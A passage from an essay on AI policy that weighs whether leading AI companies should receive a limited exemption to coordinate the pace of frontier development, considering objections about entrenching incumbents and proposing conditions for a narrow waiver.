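The obvious objection is that a leading company would welcome the government's help in staying ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. An agreement on pace could preserve the companies' current ranking. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. The same worry applies to countries, since a 52% vote for the United States would turn a possibly temporary lead into a constitutional right.

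In reply to the complaint about countries, Forethought admits that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that the likely alternative is an America that dominates AGI with no formal limits. If that is true, a 52% vote with some real checks gives other countries more than they would have had. This argument depends heavily on the checks working and the privilege ending, which are the weakest parts of the draft.

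The reply is less persuasive for companies, because a government doesn't have to bargain for their consent. South Africa's ANC bargained with an army it couldn't defeat, whereas Congress can require AI companies to admit evaluators or limit a training run. One of the Chamber's experts recommended regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the incentives to keep their models safe. A company may fight such a law, and Congress may fail to pass it, but neither is comparable to a coup. Amodei's turn towards legislation in November suggests that he doesn't regard a deal among the companies as a substitute.

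A narrow waiver could still be worth granting while Congress debates. It would do less harm if it covered only conversations about safety, required the companies to publish what they agreed, and expired on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it. Smaller competitors should also be able to attend, since an agreement on pace may suit the leading companies much better than those trying to catch up. If the companies turned down a waiver on those terms, there would be much more reason to share Ferguson's suspicion.
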